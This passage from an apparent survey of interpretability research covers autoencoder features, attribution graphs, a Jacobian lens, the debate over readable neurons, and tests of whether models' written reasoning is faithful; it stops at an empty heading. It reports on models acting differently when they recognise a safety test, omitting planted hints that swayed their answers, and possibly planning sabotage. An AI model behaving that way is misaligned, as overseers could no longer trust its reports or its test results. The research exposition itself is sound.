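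Templeton and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing a feature's activation changed what the model wrote. When Anthropic turned the bridge feature up, Claude's answers began to centre on the bridge, whatever the user had asked about. This is much better evidence that the feature represents the bridge in a form that the rest of the network uses. It does have a weakness, which is that a very strong push may put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The experiment then shows what the feature can do, and perhaps not what it usually does. (Whether such edits are a better way to steer a model than a prompt is a separate question.)

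### Tracing the steps of an answer

To explain an answer, researchers need to know how one feature activates another, as well as which features are active. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using diagrams they call attribution graphs.

The researchers first built a replacement model, using a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. In this model, about 30 million features replace the neurons in the feed-forward steps and are trained to reproduce the neurons' output as closely as possible. Because the match is imperfect, the researchers add "error nodes" for each prompt, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The features do not replace the attention steps, so the researchers copy the pattern of attention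 from the original model and treat it as fixed.

Next they run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, remove whatever had little effect, and group features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppress or activate features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as predicted.

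Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but the model might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to activate "say Austin", and a shortcut skipped the Texas step.

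The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features left the Texas features active, but the model wrote something that was not a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to get a set of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this, so some part of the network must have taken whatever state was represented at the intermediate step and produced its capital. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, but the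 researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

A language model produces one token at a time, but it can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected words earlier in the line, making the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison.

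To test how general this was, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with that word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always select its rhyme in advance, or the replacement model may lack a feature for the selected word.

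Another experiment showed that the model can use the same features in several languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely shared features for the idea of an opposite and for size, and separate ones for the language of the answer. The researchers could replace each of these three groups of features independently. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. But they had to set the new features to six times their ordinary level, and such an unnaturally strong intervention is harder to interpret.

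These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism, partly because they did not explain attention. In the French example, the "opposite" features crucially changed which earlier tokens the model attended to, but the graph could not show this.

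### Words a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported a simpler way to read activations. They looked only for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their method needs no autoencoder and produces a ranked list of words.

It works on the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads and adds to. Take this vector at some intermediate layer ℓ and call it h_ℓ. A tiny change in h_ℓ would change the vectors at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how much each number in the final vector would change. The researchers calculated Jacobians at many positions in 1,000 prompts and averaged them to get a single matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. They then applied this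 "Jacobian lens" to any vector they wanted to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. The rest of the formula is the model's own final step, in which norm rescales the vector and W produces the token scores for the softmax function.

Averaging over many prompts separates what a representation means from its effect in a single prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a representation of a spider makes the answer "8" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, that link to the number should largely disappear, while the link to the word "spider" remains.

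Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

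They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" direction might already contain a trace of "8" that changed the answer directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at markedly earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the network uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

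If many parts of the network can use the same representation, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, however, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens uses the wrong directions for them.

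The representations that the lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations (how much they differ from one token to the next). To test whether this small part mattered, the researchers built representations of intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each one into the part the lens picks out, roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the part the lens picks out changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from affecting the other part.

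Other abilities hardly depend on these representations. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, across the widest band of layers tested, cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

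Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, who changed the report partly in response to their questions. An explainer on Hugging Face's *J-Space* page reproduced a small example on an open model and concluded that the result does not settle the question of subjective experience. The evidence about how the model answers two-step questions does not depend on the comparison with consciousness.

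The lens can name only concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these are noise or something they fail to recognise. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will depend on these representations, or explain how a concept becomes one of them.

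The lens is relevant to Bowman's worry that a model might learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. During some safety tests, the lens's output included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that the test had not revealed. A developer who had looked only at the model's answers would have been too confident in its safety. But the researchers do not claim that a model is safe if the lens finds nothing suspicious, because harmful behaviour could become automatic and bypass these representations, just as continuing a Spanish passage does.

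### Missing information and misleading scores

Sparse autoencoders also miss some of a model's internal activity. In the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Making the dictionary larger also produced many inactive features. In the autoencoder with 34 million features, roughly 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

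The third of the variance that an autoencoder fails to rebuild might be unimportant, or it might contain what a researcher is looking for. The workspace experiments show that even a tenth of the variance can account for most of an effect. Researchers can find out whether the missing part matters only by using the features for a task and comparing the result with that of a simpler method.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in work published in March 2025. They wanted to detect when a user was asking Gemma 2, a model with published weights, for something harmful, and they made the task difficult on purpose. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get round the model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful because they contained a dangerous-sounding instruction, but they asked the model only to count its words. The final test used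 jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

For comparison, the team used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products, and classifies the request by the total. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

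The team also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, and it too did worse on the unfamiliar requests. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information the task required. The features did help the team notice that many examples in one of its datasets shared an irrelevant formatting quirk. Even so, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Where autoencoders had seemed promising, such as in finding poor-quality data, simple methods without them did about as well. In a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that a lower reconstruction loss may not make an autoencoder more useful.

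Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that a detector using only a few of an autoencoder's concepts might do no better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe, even if the autoencoder had split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. A member of the team replied that such a large gap implied the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had also changed its priorities because of several other disappointing results. Marks has a point about this one test, since a probe trained on labelled examples of harmful requests has an advantage at finding them. That advantage disappears when nobody knows in advance what to look for, and a list of features may still be useful then, as the formatting quirk shows.

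Researchers often evaluate the features an autoencoder finds by having a language model describe each one, then scoring how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on this measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and got scores similar to those for trained networks. A random network still turns each word into its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a description of the feature will score well.

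A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. The Dallas experiment avoids this problem because a random network has not learned state capitals, so replacing Texas with California inside it would not produce "Sacramento". Results from interventions deserve more weight than the proportion of features that someone can describe.

### What became less opaque

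All of this work mainly reduces mechanistic opacity. The autoencoders let researchers say what some directions in a model's activations represent. The attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens went further by showing how some intermediate steps lead to an answer. Researchers can now partly explain in ordinary words how a model answers a two-step question about capitals or spiders, and test the explanation by changing the intermediate step, but they cannot do this for most prompts.

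A linear probe explains much less about a model. It can show that the activations contain enough information to recognise a harmful request, but not how the network computed that information or whether the network uses it. A company that only wants to catch such requests may not need to know this, provided it keeps testing the probe on new kinds of request.

The methods do little to reduce access opacity. In the 2024 paper, Anthropic's researchers withheld the model's size and removed the units from some of the graphs. Outsiders can apply the published methods to models with open weights, as in the explainer on Hugging Face, but they cannot check the findings on Claude.

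Decomposing a model's activity also makes its behaviour only slightly more predictable. Researchers used the swaps to predict how an edited model would answer, but the predictions failed in nearly a third of the two-step trials, even on the larger models. With an unedited model, researchers must run it on a prompt before they can read any activations. They can then sometimes predict a little of what it will write next. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found candidates for the last word of a line before the model had written the line's first word.

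## Are individual neurons easier to read than researchers assumed?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that they had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped to build the case against neurons in a 2020 study of an image classifier and a 2023 project at OpenAI. He now holds, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that researchers can study them directly.

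Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that stands to gain if he is right. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

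### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata re-examined the familiar grid of images for this neuron, looking for a single thing they might have in common, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

People can find something in common between almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, are both things people keep at home. A description is more credible if it also fits images that nobody used to come up with it. According to IBTimes UK, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The V-shape description fits these images better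 than "things people keep at home", which wrongly excludes the flames and includes the dobermann. Still, a few chosen images cannot show how often the V-shape description fails.

Cammarata also withdraws the example he and his colleague Chris Olah used in 2020 to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination, but he now says that none do. This matters because storing a feature across several neurons is useful only if another part of the network can recover it.

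He thinks InceptionV1 was hard to interpret mostly because of its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the smallest versions should instead have had the strangest mixtures.

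This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers, although it relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. It does not settle the question for language models, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to something closely related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it responded to both "iy" and "do it yourself" by chance.

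If superposition explains why a neuron has several triggers, the neuron may acquire any new trigger during training that rarely occurs together with the old ones, whereas under recursive generalization each new trigger should be related to an earlier one. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find. Their new triggers were related to earlier ones, and he says the same has held everywhere he has looked.

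Sometimes the inputs that a trained neuron responds to have a connection that is hard to see. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

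In other cases, the contexts in which a neuron activates are connected by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

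These findings explain why a neuron has several triggers, but some ambiguity remains. When the "iy" neuron is active, an observer still has to check the rest of the network, or the text, to know whether two letters or a phrase about home repairs triggered it.

### What the percentages count

People who discuss the essay often quote two of its figures, 1.7% and 90%. The figures in circulation count different things:

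| Share | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, with 307,200 neurons | Neurons that passed the most generous measure of OpenAI's 2023 project |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning, in Cammarata's 2026 estimate |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with two related jobs |
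| 2–4% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles that Cammarata does not yet understand |

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In models like Qwen3, a neuron calculates two numbers and multiplies them, so the result can be far above or far below zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by this result, to the token's vector. A negative activation therefore has the opposite effect to a positive one, so it makes sense to describe the two separately. But counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result more favourable. A neuron that responds to ships when positive and to tax law when negative has two unrelated jobs, yet it counts as two poles with one job each. Even if we ignore such cases, if the 90% of poles that are clean were spread at random, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

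thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The model changed as well as the unit, and so did the tools and the standard. The 2023 project scored each neuron by how well a language model's description predicted its activations. A neuron with one obvious main job and many weaker responses could easily fail that test and still count as having "one main job" in 2026.

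The 70% figure is more informative because it and the 1.7% figure both concern GPT-2 XL. The increase must therefore come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both, since sampling error would account for only about 4 percentage points either way. Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method.

Better tools probably explain part of why individual neurons now seem easier to read. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions because his tool covered only the text before each activation. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat".

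Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too lenient. IBTimes UK reports that several of the neurons in the essay still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the share depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. The Titanic neuron, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata at one point took the overall figure out of the essay, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron than how many neurons pass a threshold. That priority suits a scientist studying how networks learn better than someone who wants to know how often a label will be wrong.

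### How well the labels predict activations

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*Media Monitor*, 2026). The technical paper Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the feed-forward step consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

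The team, which included Cammarata, first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This somewhat supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But the loss is an average, so a small rise could hide a large effect on a few unusual tokens.

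AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each one. The team gave these descriptions to another model, the judge, which was 95% accurate at telling passages where a neuron fired from random text. This test is fairly easy, since a judge told only that the Titanic neuron had something to do with ships would probably pass it.

In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with those the judge predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the team considered recoverable. So the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

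Tigges and colleagues also make a more modest claim than their essay's title. They say that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, and they accept that some are polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A rare role like this may hardly affect the average scores, but someone would need to know about it if it were dangerous.

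The result for weak activations came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in every other family of ordinary, single-network models. The post also reports that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if we count a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. A study to test the 90% figure itself had not yet appeared at the end of November.

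Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B are unexplained. If the same share of active neurons in the largest Gemma model were unexplained, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would take part in producing each token.

### From labels to behaviour

Even with a perfect label for every neuron, we could not predict what a model will do from the labels alone. Suppose a medical chatbot has two neurons. Neuron D is 1 if the user mentions a dose of medicine and 0 otherwise, and neuron C is 1 if the user mentions a child and 0 otherwise. The chatbot adds a safety warning if a score is above 0.5. The score is D + C − 1 in version A and D − C in version B. If a user mentions both a dose and a child, version A adds the warning and version B does not, although the neurons have the same labels in both.

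| The user mentions | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1, no warning | 0, no warning |
| A dose only | 0, no warning | 1, warning |
| A child only | 0, no warning | −1, no warning |
| A child's dose | 1, warning | 0, no warning |

Both versions have the same complete and correct labels. But a parent who asks about a child's dose gets a warning from version A and none from version B. To predict whether the warning appears, we have to know how the network combines the two neurons. That is easy to find out here, but the neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and its output can depend on much larger groups.

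Nanda makes the same point in Hindustan Times with a deliberately strange example. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but combined with a neuron for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world. He accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but doubts that they can guarantee a complete understanding.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. That is far below Cammarata's 90%, but both figures could be roughly right if Hilton is counting explanations of how neurons work together, not just labels for individual neurons.

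A model's recall of a fact can depend on a combination of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually. But one neuron's label would not have been enough to predict whether the model would still answer correctly without that neuron.

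In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata replies that understanding of a network accumulates as it does in a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved part limits what the neighbouring parts can be. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception. Tigges and colleagues have begun to study the connections between neurons, tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output. Cammarata himself says the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. The idea would be much more convincing if researchers used the labels and connections to predict a model's answers to new prompts before running the model to check.

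## Does a model's own account show how it reached its answer?

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much quicker than tracing its neurons and features. Unlike the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, a language model will answer questions about itself, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often treat this text as showing how the model works internally. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning, 244 regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

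An account is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A correct account can still be unfaithful. For example, a student who copies an answer from her neighbour may then write a valid proof of it, but the proof would not show where she got the answer.

### Before and after the answer

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It becomes part of the context, so it can affect the answer. If a model writes "8 × 2 = 16" and then adds 7, the written 16 can be a real step in the calculation. But the network also performs a long calculation for every token, so it might reach an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it.

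An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce that answer. It may still be accurate if the model can recover what it did, or if the explanation describes a standard method that the model happened to use. A report on internal states, such as "I was already thinking of a rabbit", is faithful only if the activations it describes caused the report. A model could instead write that sentence only because people write such things.

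Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's later explanation of an output is itself an output like any other, and deserves no more trust than the one it explains. When a user asks for an explanation, the program runs the model again and predicts more tokens. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the original output. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

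Sarkar's argument depends on the "if". When the model writes E, its attention steps draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, including those of O, so some information about how O came about is available. Only experiments can show whether the model uses that information. Sarkar is right that a model can write a plausible explanation without using it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its method differed from the method it used. Using attribution graphs, the researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate is between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5, and the model can find it without carrying. But when the researchers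 asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

The explanation works for checking that 95 is correct, but it is a poor guide to the model's mistakes. A pupil who makes mistakes in carrying goes wrong only on sums that need a carry. A model whose path for estimating the rough total is faulty could also be out by ten on 31 + 42, which needs no carry.

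### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they often add one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

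Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggestions in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), ran the same kind of test on models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

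Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 41,832 runs in total. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Among the kinds of hint, the supposed earlier answers had the lowest rate, at 35.5%. These rates depend on how acknowledgment is judged, since three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

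A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the reasoning with the answer that a user would see. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

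One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 visible answers. Such omissions need not be deceptive, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But if a company hid the full reasoning, its customers would miss most of the evidence, which is a problem of access opacity.

Even the reasoning does not always reveal the hint, and the 11.8% figure may understate how often it leaves the hint out. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. A model may also mention a hint, claim to disregard it and then follow it.

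Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. No text of reasonable length can report everything a network computes. A hint may also influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. If the hint is that a professor favours option B, the model may list arguments for B that then lead it to choose B.

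Researchers tested three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For one model given the professor's opinion, it changed in roughly 20–40% of cases, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning did affect the answer. For the other two models, the share was mostly below 20%.

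Zaman and Srivastava also generated many attempts at each question and estimated how often at least one in 16 would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90%, which they take as a sign that single attempts are often just incomplete. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt independently mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

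1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts (p = 0.13) could score 89% when given 16 attempts (k = 16). Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous kinds of hint.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful accounts is useful for studying how models work, but it does little to reassure a person who relies on them. A doctor who reads sound arguments for a diagnosis would want to know if the model had produced them only because a colleague had suggested that diagnosis.

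### Cross-examination

People also give confident but mistaken reasons for what they do. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, argue that we still trust each other because we ask questions and look for contradictions, and they recommend doing the same with AI systems. They accept that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that should get opposite answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far better on one question than the other and its errors fitted a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type.

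One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In a larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied in 198 of 200 answers that the river is south of the salt flat. In one of these, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But it also denied in 126 of 200 answers that the salt flat is south of the river. In one of those, it did not mention hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

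The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect the leaning in a model's activations before the model began to reason. This supports the view that the model was justifying an answer it already favoured. They acknowledge that different wording may instead make a model recall different facts.

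Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test, so a model's score on one test of faithfulness is a poor guide to its score on another. Checking for consistency also misses some unfaithful accounts. If a model always gives 95 for both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, and its explanation always describes carrying the 1, its accounts will be consistent even if the model added the numbers another way.

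### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is A", without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore argues for treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR expects much dangerous behaviour, such as planning sabotage, to be complicated enough to require writing down intermediate steps.

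To test the idea, METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were hard to work out. One was an email that contained a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and said the answer to the problem was the riddle's solution plus 4. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if a model had at most about a 1% chance of solving it without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

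METR's standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests. In an example METR made up, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to the result. METR counts this reasoning as faithful in the looser sense because the model shows the steps, even though it gives a false account of where they came from. That may be enough for someone who only wants to detect a model doing something it should not.

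METR also gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common the behaviour is. If it occurred in one run in 1,000, a million runs would produce 993 correct flags and about 38,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. A company could use the detector to choose which runs to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a run had used a clue.

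The experiment has two other limitations. The researchers used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and they acknowledge that this may also have made the models mention the clues more often. They also kept only clues that the models could reliably solve by reasoning, so the experiment did not test tasks that are too hard even with written reasoning. In those tasks, the text may contain no real working. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it inside the network. For the much easier square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step the model had written.

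### Reports on internal states

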